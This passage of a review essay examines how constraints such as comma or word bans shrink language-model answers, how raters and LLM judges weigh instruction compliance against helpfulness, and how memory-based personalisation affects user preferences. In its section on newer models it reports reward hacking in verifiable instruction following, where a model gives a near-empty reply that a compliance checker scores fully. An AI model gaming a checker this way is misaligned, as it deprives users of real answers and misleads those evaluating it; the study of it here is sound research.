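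This gives the researchers pairs in which one answer is more compliant and the other has more content, which ordinary preference data rarely isolate. From these pairs they could measure how much content the models left out. They didn't measure which answer people would choose after asking for no commas themselves.

### The questions and the bans

The 40 prompts ask for explanations, practical advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, with ten of each. Typical ones are "Explain gradient descent in simple terms" and "How can I improve my time management skills?" The researchers added one of eight constraints to each prompt:

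- no commas
- no colons
- no semicolons
- no bullet points, numbered lists or dashes used to make lists
- no use of the word "the"
- no "however", "therefore", "moreover", "furthermore" or "additionally"
- no commas or colons
- no commas or lists

The main experiments used three downloadable models (Llama, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each downloadable model answered every prompt three times without a constraint and three times under each constraint.

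A program checked whether the answers complied. On average, Llama complied 93.7% of the time and Qwen 95.6%, with rates above 90% for most constraints. Llama's lowest rate was 65.8%, on the colon constraint, because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". Qwen's rate on the semicolon constraint was 83.3%. Most of the content loss therefore occurred in answers that followed the prompt's instructions.

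LLM judges rated the constrained answers as less comprehensive than the unconstrained ones for every model. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by 31%. Llama's fell by 27.0% under a ban on commas, 22.6% under a ban on "the", and only 12.9% under a ban on lists. Banning colons as well as commas increased Llama's drop only slightly, to 29.8%.

Few people would ask for an explanation without commas, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues present the bans as a stress test. They also tried four instructions that a company might really give a chatbot. Asking for a professional tone lowered comprehensiveness by 12% to 20%, again according to an LLM judge. Forbidding openers such as "Certainly!" lowered it by 17.6% for Llama and 40.4% for Qwen, whose answers shrank from 448 words to 113. An instruction to hedge claims lowered it by about 26% for both models. Asking for plain language reduced it the most, but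 someone who asks for no jargon presumably wants a simpler answer, so part of that drop comes from following the instruction.

### What the human raters saw

Ten people with graduate-level STEM education rated 960 pairs of answers, 320 for each of the three downloadable models. Each pair had one constrained and one unconstrained answer, in random order. The raters scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria.

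| Change in score under a constraint | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of key ideas | −14.3% | −22.5% | −41.4% |
| Comprehensiveness | −17.4% | −27.0% | −46.9% |
| Correctness | −6.0% | −11.2% | −21.8% |
| Helpfulness | −17.1% | −27.4% | −43.7% |
| Conciseness | −5.5% | −14.7% | −27.3% |
| Readability | −8.5% | −15.1% | −31.5% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues class the first four criteria as information and the last two as surface. They report that information scores fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as surface scores, and they take this as confirmation that the answers lost real content. Their information average leaves out correctness, the criterion that fell least. Including it lowers the range to 1.3 to 2.0, which still supports their point but less strongly.

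The two groups of criteria are also less separate than they look. Raters scored the constrained answers as less concise, even though they were much shorter, because the instructions described a short response with little in it as "empty, not concise". Missing content thus lowered a score meant to measure the surface of an answer. Raters' general approval of an answer may also have affected its scores, as Hosking and colleagues found with crowdworkers' error reports. Qwen's constrained answers lost over a fifth of their score for correctness, although leaving points out doesn't make the remaining ones false.

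The raters saw the original question without the added constraint, and the researchers didn't tell them what the constraints were or which answer had been written under one. This was a sensible way to measure lost content, but it means the raters' judgments don't reflect any value they might place on compliance, which matters most to anyone interested in preference.

Some of the drop in readability may be a penalty for obeying the constraint. When told to avoid "the", Qwen began an answer with "Vaccines introduce small amounts of weakened or dead microorganisms into body". A rater who doesn't know about the ban will read that as bad English, while the person who imposed it would know why "the" is missing.

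The helpfulness scores have the same limitation. They measure how useful each answer would be to someone who had asked only the original question. Suppose a user wants an answer without commas because they will paste it into a program that starts a new column at every comma. The program would split the fuller answer across columns, so the user might prefer the shorter one. The raters could not take that into account.

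The raters also never chose which answer was better overall. The unconstrained answer scored higher for coverage in 78% of Mistral's pairs, 97% of Llama's and 99% of Qwen's, but these figures come from comparing two ratings on one criterion, so they don't measure the share of people who would prefer the answer that breaks the constraint.

Showing the judge both answers side by side also makes the loss look larger. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, the constrained ones scored only 3.5% lower on average, compared with a 23.4% loss in comprehensiveness when it saw both. The format explains only part of this gap, because the two tests used different criteria and the side-by-side instructions told the judge to be discriminating. But a user who sees only a short, comma-free answer may be satisfied with it, whereas a pairwise comparison shows them what it left out.

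### How many claims survive

Ratings of comprehensiveness could partly reflect a preference for longer answers. To check this, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o list 11 to 20 factual claims from an unconstrained answer, then look for each claim in the constrained answer to the same prompt, counting paraphrases as matches. Eight prompts gave 192 pairs and 3,355 checks.

On average, the shorter answers kept 49.8% of the original claims in 49.0% of the original length. Qwen's answers kept 38.2% of the claims in 26.9% of the length, so they had more claims per word but still omitted most of the original ones. A model that had only cut repetition would have kept nearly all of them.

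Answers written under the ban on lists, by contrast, kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues regard this as the clearest sign that an answer can lose content without becoming much shorter.

The constrained answers may also have made new points that GPT-4o couldn't record, because it took its list of claims only from the unconstrained answers. Mistral's list-free answers contained only 59% of the original claims, even though they were slightly longer than its ordinary answers. They may have used the remaining space to make other points, or to join sentences together, in which case they would have said less.

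The detailed figures suggest that the constrained answers replaced at least some of the lost claims with new ones. Across the eight constraints, Llama's answers kept between 49% and 93% of their length, but between 55% and 62% of their claims. The comprehensiveness scores that GPT-4o-mini gave them varied far more than the share of claims kept. Llama's score fell 27.0% when it couldn't use commas and 12.9% when it couldn't use lists, although its answers kept nearly the same share of claims in both cases. New claims in the longer, list-free answers would explain this difference, but the judge may also have rewarded length.

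Comparing two unconstrained answers from the same model to the same question would be a useful control, but the published counts don't include it. Such answers will differ in their examples and details, so the 49.8% probably overstates how much content the constraints removed. If they shared only 65% of their claims, most of the apparent loss under the ban on lists would be normal variation. Such variation can hardly account for Qwen's comma-free answers, which had shrunk to about a tenth of their original length.

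### Writing first and obeying second

If avoiding commas made a full answer impossible, people would have to choose between compliance and content. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether it does by having the model answer each question with no constraint, then rewrite its answer to obey the constraint. They used ten prompts and two constraints (no commas and no "the").

| Share of original length kept | Constraint given at the start | Answer first, then rewrite |
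|---|---|---|
| Llama | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen | 13% | 59% |

In one case, Qwen's ordinary explanation of vaccines had 402 words. When the initial prompt banned "the", the answer was a single paragraph of 55 words. The two-step version had 323 words and kept all seven numbered steps. Qwen had more trouble avoiding commas. Its rewrites without them kept only 40% of the original length, and a few had four words or fewer.

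So full answers that obey these bans exist, and the models can usually write them. The conflict between compliance and content seems to come mostly from how the models respond to a constraint rather than from the task itself. People's preferences between a short, compliant answer and a full, non-compliant one may therefore matter less than they seem to, because a better model could give an answer that is both full and compliant.

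Some of the recovery in this test could come from the rewriting prompt's explicit request to stay comprehensive, which the original constrained prompt didn't include. The researchers also measured recovery by word count, so we don't know how many claims were recovered. The human raters didn't compare the two-step answers with the others.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, provide some independent support. They asked models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting markup language, and had GPT-5.2 judge the writing. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 when it wrote normally first and then converted the result. For GPT-5-nano, the losses were 4.8 and 1.5 points. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the judge wasn't simply reacting to how the LaTeX looked.

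Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues blame instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They gave the same bans to versions of the three downloadable models without this training, and found only small, inconsistent effects. They argue that tuning teaches a model a few templates for a good answer, with headings, lists and a familiar opening, and that when a ban blocks the template, the model can only answer minimally. But the untuned models' answers were often repetitive and disorganised, so there was also less quality for a ban to remove.

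The researchers also examined the models' internal states just before the models began to write. A linear formula applied to those states accounted for 51% to 93% of the variation in answer length, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that a short answer is already set before the model writes its first word. But two thirds of the prompts in this test contained a ban, and answers under a ban were much shorter, so a formula that only detected the ban would predict length quite well. It would predict length best for the model whose answers shrank most, which is the pattern the researchers found.

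### Whether newer models still lose content

Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o-mini and this version of Mistral all date from 2024. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested two newer downloadable models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and each lost about 38% of its comprehensiveness. The problem persists in tests on more capable models, but those tests rely on LLM judges or automatic marking rather than human raters.

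The closest test uses IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint that a program can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, with constraints harder than a ban on commas, such as writing two statements for every question. One example asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A model can write a usable recipe or obey the constraint, but would struggle to do both. They found that many models prioritized the recipe, while models rewarded in training for compliance tended to prioritize the constraint.

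Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested current frontier models on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how well each answer dealt with the underlying request, from 1 to 10. All the tested models scored well on the request alone and lower with a constraint added, and the scores of the most compliant models tended to fall the most. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 without a constraint. When asked to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00, though the program that checks compliance gave that answer full marks.

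Some IFBench constraints interfere with the task, so part of this loss may be unavoidable. But a proper answer could easily include five numbers, and DeepSeek's reply looks more like the minimal answers that Llama and Qwen gave.

Training models to meet constraints appears to make the problem worse. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model only for meeting constraints, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, which compares general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Yoon and colleagues trained small models similarly, in five configurations. Average compliance rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

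The researchers then changed the reward. A compliant answer earned a small bonus if the original model, given the request without the constraint, assigned it about the same probability as its own answers. It earned nothing if it was suspiciously predictable, as repeated phrases are. Under the new reward, compliance rose to 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.59. That gain in compliance was less than half as large as before, so the change reduced the conflict but did not remove it. On prompts where the models met the constraint only after training, quality fell by 0.28 points under the new reward and by 2.05 under the old one.

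A constraint can lower a model's accuracy even when the model's earlier correct answer already met it. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems in maths, question answering and code that a model had already solved. They described five features of its correct answer, such as the length and a word it had used, and added them to the problem as constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved 91.4% of the problems again, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%. These answers are either right or wrong, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the loss.

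Some of that loss occurs even without the constraints. When Qi and colleagues only reworded maths problems to make them longer, six models solved 93% to 98% of them again, compared with 87% to 91% under the constraints. For five of the six, rewording alone accounts for roughly half the loss or more. Telling the models to put the correct solution before the constraints didn't eliminate the loss, which makes it a little less likely that the request to stay comprehensive explains all the recovery in the two-step test.

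More encouragingly, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy on reasoning tasks when Lee and colleagues merely asked for a particular format. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that commercial models have learned to handle formats but not banned words, since GPT-4o-mini did badly when words were banned. But GPT-4o-mini is older than the other three models, so age could explain the difference just as well.

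*Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. When a method made the models obey the bans more often, another model could still guess the word about as well. However, one of the two guessing models hardly ever succeeded, so its results had little room to get worse. Taboo also differs from tasks where the constraint is unrelated to the goal, such as explaining vaccines without commas, because the bans are the point of the game.

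### An experiment with raters who know the constraint

These studies measure how much content answers lose when they obey a constraint. To find out whether people would accept that loss, a researcher needs to show them the constraint and vary compliance and content separately. Nobody seems to have done this with human raters. The two-step method makes it feasible because it can produce answers that are both full and compliant, which are the hardest to get.

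| | Many useful points | Few useful points |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the constraint | Full answer, rewritten to comply | Short answer written under the constraint |
| Breaks the constraint | Full answer written freely | The same answer with points removed |

One group of raters would read the whole prompt, including the constraint and the reason for it, such as the program that splits text at commas, and choose the answer they would rather receive. A second group would judge the same pairs without seeing the constraint. Both groups would mark down a rewritten answer that reads awkwardly, so the difference between their choices would show the effect of knowing the constraint.

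The most direct test compares the full answer that breaks the constraint with the thin one that obeys it. The majority's choice shows whether compliance or the missing content matters more to them, at least for that constraint. An even split could mean that each rater values the two about equally, or that half the raters always prefer compliance and the other half always prefer content. Having each rater judge many pairs would distinguish these explanations.

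The other comparisons would show whether the weights in the logistic model still add when the two qualities conflict. Suppose the compliant answer wins 90% of the time when both answers are full, and the fuller answer wins 80% of the time when both comply. If the weights add, the thin compliant answer should beat the full non-compliant one about 69% of the time.

If the answer that obeys the constraint but says less wins 90% of the time instead, people are probably treating the constraint as a condition that an answer has to meet before its content counts. Comparing the two answers that break the constraint would test this. The fuller one should still win 80% of the time if people weigh compliance and content additively, but only about half the time if they treat the constraint as a condition.

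| Result among raters who know the constraint | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The full answer wins even when it breaks the constraint | Helpfulness outweighs compliance for this constraint and this much content |
| The thin compliant answer wins about as often as the weights predict | People trade one quality against the other |
| The thin compliant answer wins far more often, and content hardly matters once both answers break the constraint | Compliance is a condition for being useful |
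| Raters choose as if they had never seen the constraint | They don't care about it, or they didn't notice the breach |

To separate the two explanations in the last row, the researcher could highlight every breach for half the raters, since one comma in 400 words is easy to overlook. If highlighting changes their choices, raters care about the constraint but don't check whether answers obey it, so votes cast without highlighting would understate its importance.

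A single set of four answers would test only one amount of lost content. Removing a tenth of the points, then a third, then half would show roughly where people stop accepting the loss. The constraint should vary too. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) left to future research the question of how long people want answers to be under different instructions, and the reason for a limit probably matters as much as the limit. Someone who wrote "about 100 words" out of habit might be happy with 140, but someone filling in a form that cuts off text after 100 words can't use a longer answer.

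## Ratings made under guidelines that put the instruction first

Some researchers tell annotators to judge compliance first, on the view that an answer's other qualities count only if it complies. An answer that doesn't do what the user asked may be useless to them, however deep or polished it is. For example, a detailed guide to Lisbon won't help someone who asked about Porto. A form that cuts off text after 100 words will lose the end of a longer answer, and a program that takes a number as input can't use an essay.

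Researchers also have a practical reason to favour compliance. Judgements that other people can reproduce make a better standard for testing models, and two careful people can usually agree on whether an answer is in French or has three sections, even if they can't agree on which of two answers is more insightful.

The point about usefulness is hard to dispute when an answer does the wrong task, but compliance and helpfulness coincide in such cases. The Lisbon guide, for example, doesn't follow the instruction and is also useless to the user. The point is weaker for constraints such as length limits, because most managers who asked for a 100-word summary could still use one of 140 words.

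### How LLMBar rules out taste

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers, to test LLM judges. They thought earlier tests depended too much on personal taste. In one pair they discarded, the instruction is to write a yes-or-no question, and the answers are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The original dataset records the lunch question as better, although both answers follow the instruction.

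In every LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it. To get the 100 "Natural" pairs, the researchers drew on existing preference datasets and rewrote or discarded any pair without an objectively better answer. For the 319 "Adversarial" pairs, they looked for wrong answers that seem more attractive than the right ones. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right answer is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula in full sentences and never gives the area.

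The researchers showed each candidate pair for the Adversarial set to four ChatGPT-based judges, in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Because the set contains only pairs that these judges got right at most half the time, it can't show how often attractive but non-compliant answers occur in ordinary use.

### How far the experts agreed

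Two of the paper's authors, who had not helped make the pairs, judged a sample of 80. They had to pick the answer in each pair that better followed the instruction, and they agreed on 75 pairs (94%). Zeng and colleagues contrast this with 66% agreement in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two earlier datasets of general preferences.

That contrast makes compliance look easier to agree on than it probably is. The LLMBar raters were researchers on the project, and their colleagues had already removed the ambiguous pairs. They rated 80 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for their agreement runs from about 86% to 97%. The MT-Bench figure also depends on how researchers count agreement. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of LLM judges, reports it as 81%, probably because the lower figure includes ties. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of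 the time, and a separate group who hadn't produced any training data agreed 77.3% of the time.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, provide better evidence because they didn't choose answers for being easy to judge. Annotators with university training marked whether each answer met or broke each constraint on a list. Two annotators working independently gave the same verdict 92% of the time, but most answers met most constraints, so they would often have agreed by chance. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.67, compared with 0.489 for the raw preferences in HelpSteer2. The two studies used different scales and raters, but the higher agreement in *IF-RewardBench* supports the claim that people agree more readily on compliance than on overall preference.

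### LLM judges under an instruction-first rule

Zeng and colleagues tested each judge with and without a set of rules. Under the rules, a judge should first consider whether an answer "honestly/precisely/closely executes the instruction", and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and detail. The judge should also treat any content beyond what the instruction requires as a fault.

| Pairs | Source of the worse answer | Number | GPT-4's accuracy | With the rules |
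|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Existing datasets, with corrections | 100 | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Adversarial | Written for a similar instruction in the same dataset | 134 | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Adversarial | Written for a similar instruction that GPT-4 made up | 92 | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial | GPT-4, told to seem right but be unhelpful | 47 | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Adversarial | The researchers | 46 | 75.0% | 80.4% |

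The rules helped GPT-4 most when the worse answer answered a different instruction. They made almost no difference when that answer was on the right subject but subtly unhelpful. There are only 47 such pairs, but the result makes sense, because telling a judge to put the instruction first doesn't help it notice that an answer is unhelpful.

Weaker judges did much worse. Without the rules, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B averaged about 32% across the four Adversarial groups, below the 50% they would get by guessing. ChatGPT's score is unfairly low because the researchers had selected pairs it had judged incorrectly.

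Judges have improved a lot since then. Liu and colleagues tested 38 models with a simple prompt from the LLMBar paper. On the Adversarial pairs, the models averaged 60.2%, but GPT-4o scored 84.5% and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 88.6%. Wen and colleagues report 88.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 88.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and consider LLMBar nearly saturated. These newer judges score about the same as o1-mini, perhaps because some of LLMBar's labels are open to reasonable dispute.

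### Most of the better answers are also more helpful

In one LLMBar pair, a user asks for a nickname. One answer is "Sure, your new nickname is 'Nickname'", and the other asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves. The question is labelled the better answer, and Zeng and colleagues say it adheres better to the instruction. By the definitions used here, the first answer complied, though badly, and the second didn't supply a nickname. The preferred answer is the goal-addressing one, because it is more likely to lead to a nickname the user would like.

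Other examples are similar. When a user asks for a detailed plan for a science project, a polished plan for a time machine is labelled the worse answer because nobody can build one. When a user asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017, a single sentence about the independence referendum is labelled better than a paragraph on the region's culture and economy that never mentions the vote. Someone who cared only about helpfulness would make the same choices. High agreement on LLMBar therefore shows that experts can recognise an answer that meets the user's request even when the alternative looks more attractive, but not that they value compliance above helpfulness.

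Zeng and colleagues made 89 extra pairs in which helpfulness and instruction compliance conflict. They added constraints such as "exactly 23 words" to ordinary instructions, so that a weaker model's answer happened to comply and a better-written one didn't. The prompt makes meeting the constraint the first priority, even if the answer is less accurate, coherent or helpful as a result.

With the rules, GPT-4 chose the compliant answer in only 46.6% of these pairs, and its best result with any method was 55.6%. It may have miscounted words or letters, or preferred the better-written answer despite the rules. Human judgements of these pairs would have been especially interesting, but the 80 pairs in the agreement test came from the main set.

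### Newer benchmarks leave out the hard cases

IF-RewardBench is more demanding than LLMBar. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and several answers to each instruction, all from the same model. Wen and colleagues count one answer as better only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. If one answer keeps to the word limit but misses the requested tone, and the other does the reverse, neither counts as better. With this rule, they don't have to decide which constraint matters more.

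Annotators then removed pairs with an ambiguous ranking, including those in which the less compliant answer had better style, format or writing. They kept 71.2% of the pairs. Removing these pairs is sensible for a test of whether judges can detect compliance, but it discards the cases that would show which answer people prefer when the more compliant one is worse in other ways.

Even after this filtering, the constraints weren't easy to apply. New annotators' rankings had a correlation of 0.755 with the official order, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609. People were also better at confirming that an answer met a constraint (0.923 out of 1) than at detecting a breach (0.744), partly because breaches were less common. LLM judges had particular trouble with constraints on style or role-play, which require more interpretation than a word count.

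*MCJudgeBench* (2026), another benchmark with labels checked by people, has the same difficulty. It reports strong agreement between annotators, but acknowledges that some constraints have several reasonable readings and that partial compliance can be hard to tell from full compliance or none. Compliance is therefore partly a matter of judgement too, especially when a constraint asks for something like a warm tone.

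Results from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 suggest that preference training teaches models to recognise the right task better than it teaches them to check constraints. The model chose the better answer in 88.1% of LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, about as often as the best LLM judges, but its ranking on IF-RewardBench had a correlation of only 0.133 with the official order. The answers in IF-RewardBench are also more alike in quality, which would make them harder to rank in any case.

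*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, says it isn't clear in advance whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. It therefore compares only answers from the same model, which keeps their quality roughly equal. It also drops the strictest word-level constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because these greatly reduced the quality of the answers.

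### What the guidelines decide

When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data for InstructGPT, they told OpenAI's contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a user asked for something harmful, an answer that complied could therefore count as better in training and worse in the evaluation. The contractors also kept separate records of task failures and met constraints, which don't depend on these priorities, but in their main results Ouyang and colleagues don't test how much either one influenced the contractors' choices.

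"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback", the paper that introduced InstructGPT, acknowledges that the instructions given to contractors influenced the preferences they expressed, and it calls for more study of how different instructions would change the data. Contractors were told to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the paper suggests that this may be partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Chatbot Arena voters, who had no such guidelines, tended to mark cautious answers down, so following a guideline faithfully can produce answers that users like less.

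The guidelines for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and safety, rank a mediocre answer that stays on topic above a good one that doesn't. Few users would object, because an off-topic answer is only good for somebody who wanted something else. But the rule doesn't cover answers that stay on topic and break a constraint, such as the 140-word summary. HelpSteer2's guidelines go further and put instruction following ahead of correctness and clarity whenever they conflict.

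The rules for LLMBar's judges also change what counts as compliance, because they treat anything beyond the request, including extra depth, as a failure to follow the instruction. Someone who asks what happened in Catalonia might welcome a sentence about what followed the referendum, but a judge applying the rules strictly would mark the answer down for it.

Liu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. When they replaced the simple LLMBar prompt with longer prompts from three popular benchmarks, GPT-4o's accuracy on the same Adversarial pairs fell from 84.5% to between 70.2% and 78.8%. On MT-Bench, which covers more general preferences, its accuracy rose from 79.8% to between 83.2% and 84.0%. That rise is small for a sample of 200 pairs, and the 25 open models they tested didn't consistently show it.

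A rule that puts the instruction first also has to specify whose instruction it means. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that are supposed to take priority over the user's request. When the two conflicted, the judges in IF-RewardBench often preferred answers that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt, even though the researchers had ranked the system prompt higher. Most of the judges did worse than guessing on a group of instructions where such conflicts were frequent.

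### A contrast from video

Raters sometimes weigh instruction following heavily without being told to. *SafeSora* (2024) is a dataset of people's preferences between videos that models generated from written prompts. The guidelines did not explicitly require raters to put the instruction first, but their choices on instruction following had a correlation of up to 0.85 with their choices on overall helpfulness.

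This is better evidence of what people want than a ranking made by following a rule, but it may not apply to text. A video prompt usually describes the finished product. If someone asks for a red fox crossing a frozen river, a video that shows this gives them most of what they wanted. Someone who asks how to deal with a difficult colleague has described only a problem. Every sensible answer follows that instruction, so the answers differ in how good their advice is.

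Video models at the time probably also made more obvious mistakes than current text models do. If the prompt asks for a fox and one of the two videos shows a dog instead, instruction following will decide the choice. Two text answers will more often both attempt the right task, so compliance explains less of the preference between them. A missing fox is also easier to notice than a broken rule in a long text. Even for video, the correlation may overstate the effect of compliance, because raters who like a video overall may rate its instruction following more generously.

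### Whether users would adopt the rule

High agreement among annotators shows that they can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule reflects what users want. If guidelines told them to choose the shorter answer, they would agree almost perfectly, even if users often preferred the longer one. Putting the instruction first is a far more reasonable rule, but the case for it has to come from users.

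Researchers could test this by giving the same pairs of answers to three groups of raters. One group would be told to put the instruction first, another to put helpfulness first, and the third would have no guidelines. The people who wrote the prompts would also choose between the answers. If the instruction-first group predicted the users' choices best, the rule would be a good guide to what users want. If that group agreed most among themselves but predicted the users' choices worst, the guidelines would have made the ratings more consistent but less accurate.

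Defenders of the rule can reply that users who write an explicit constraint have already said what they want. On this argument, a rater who overlooks a 100-word limit because the longer answer seems better is overruling the user. Raters usually know less than the user about why the limit is there, so they have reason to be cautious about ignoring it.

The best support for this reply comes from Li and colleagues, who found that when requests contained constraints, meeting those constraints was the best predictor of Chatbot Arena votes. Those voters had written the requests themselves, and nobody had told them to put the instruction first.

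But most requests in that study contained no explicit constraint. For those requests, a rater who puts the instruction first can check whether each answer does the right task, but if both do, the prompt provides little other basis for choosing between them.

A rater can't tell from an explicit constraint alone how much the user would give up for it. The 89 conflict pairs in LLMBar avoid this problem because their prompts state that the constraint matters more than quality. Ordinary users rarely write this. They may also set a limit before they know what the answer will have to omit, and change their minds when they see that the shorter answer leaves out the price. The reply is therefore most convincing when the user gives a reason for the constraint, or when the reason is obvious. Otherwise, a rater still has to guess whether the user would prefer the answer that keeps to the limit or the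 one that says more.

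## Answers fitted to what is known about the user

Raters who didn't write the prompt have to guess what its writer would accept. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study from October 2026, removes much of that guesswork by having 87 people compare answers to questions they had already asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them.

Several chatbots now store information about the user, called memory, and include it in the model's hidden instructions in later conversations. Someone who once mentioned being vegetarian might then get meat-free recipes without asking for them. The model is complying with a preference that the user didn't state in the current request and that may no longer apply.

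### How the researchers built the pairs

Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. They pasted a long prompt into their own ChatGPT accounts, and ChatGPT produced short statements about their routines, tastes, work and recent activities, along with a list of recent queries. The list included only the first query from each chat and skipped any that needed an attachment or earlier context. Participants could edit the profile, and they then added specific events from the past month.

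For each query, the researchers retrieved some of these memories (nine in the published examples). GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the memories and one without. The researchers used three prompts for the answers with memory:

- The conservative prompt allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer.
- The ordinary prompt asked for clearly relevant memories and also allowed personal examples in factual answers.
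- The aggressive prompt told the model to look for personal connections every time and mention them explicitly.

The researchers then screened the pairs for large differences caused by memory and kept the top 15 for each person. The extraction prompt specifies 30 queries, but the main text gives the number as 100, so it is unclear how selective this was. Either way, the results cover cases where memory changed the answer a lot. In everyday use, many pairs would be nearly identical, and people would probably call more of them ties.

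Participants didn't know which answer used their memories, but the instructions told them that the answers differed in this way, which may have made them look harder for personal references than usual. They were asked to "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user", with five options from "A much better" to "B much better". The researchers collected about 1,000 judgements and retained 821.

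### Memory helps some answers and harms others

Under the ordinary prompt, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%. The rest were ties. Under the aggressive prompt, preference for the answer with memory fell to 34.6%, and preference for the answer without it rose to 49.3%. Under the conservative prompt, participants preferred the answer with memory only slightly more often than the one without it.

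The aggressive prompt is a case where it matters whose instruction counts. A model that mentions the user's hobbies at every opportunity is doing what the developer asked, but the user never saw that instruction and often prefers an answer that ignores it.

The results also varied by model. Under the ordinary prompt, people preferred the answers with memory more often when GPT or Claude had written them, and less often when Gemini had. The gap is clearer in the 291 pairs that participants judged "much better" one way or the other. These counts follow from the published percentages:

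| Model that wrote the answers | Strong preferences | For the answer with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 110 | 57 (52%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 136 | 40 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 34 (76%) |
| All three | 291 | 131 (45%) |

The overall figure is near 50% because personalised answers usually won for one model and usually lost for the other, so it doesn't mean that people are indifferent to memory.

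In one published example, a user asked whether to watch "them" all at once or over several evenings that week. Without memory, the model couldn't tell what "them" meant and gave general advice. With memory, it used a note about watching the Tom Holland Spider-Man trilogy to suggest one film per evening. The user rated this answer slightly better, although it also mentioned their outdoor weekends and a recent cinema trip.

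Another user had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The answer with memory proposed starting at noon, because the user's profile listed that as their most productive time. The user much preferred the other answer, which suggested similar blocks of work but added a rehearsal and a final check the next morning. It also included a question about the current time, which was sensible because noon might already have passed. The user gave no reason, so we can't tell whether the personal reference put them off or they wanted the fuller plan.

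### What predicts a strong preference

To see what mattered more generally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with 12 features to the 291 strong preferences. A positive weight favours the answer with memory. The weights are standardised, so each shows the effect of a typical difference in its feature.

| Feature | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| More headings in the answer with memory | +0.646 | × 1.91 |
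| Greater relative length of the answer with memory | +0.571 | × 1.77 |
| Relevance of the memories to the query | +0.386 | × 1.47 |
| Personal assumptions justified by the memories | +0.323 | × 1.38 |
| Unwarranted personal assumptions | −0.201 | × 0.82 |

Layout and length, neither of which involves memory, had the two largest weights in predicting people's choices, even when people judged answers to their own questions and one answer contained their own information. As in earlier studies, length may be a proxy for useful content. Because the weights are standardised, the larger weight for headings doesn't prove that people care more about headings than about relevance.

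The weight on memory relevance is especially informative because the researchers scored whether the stored information had any bearing on the question without looking at either answer. When it did, people were more likely to prefer the answer that used it. The two weights on assumptions are consistent with this, since people favoured inferences that the memories supported and marked down those that went beyond what the query established.

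Among the smaller weights, ending with a clear next action had +0.191, committing to a recommendation had +0.125, and covering more ground had −0.083. This is weak evidence that people wanted an answer they could act on more than a survey of the options. The researchers call the fit descriptive, and with only 291 pairs, weights this small could easily change in a new sample.

The study shows when complying with a stored preference makes an answer more welcome. It can't show whether helpfulness matters more than compliance with what the user typed, because none of its 12 features measures whether an answer met an explicit constraint.

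### How well the model predicts choices

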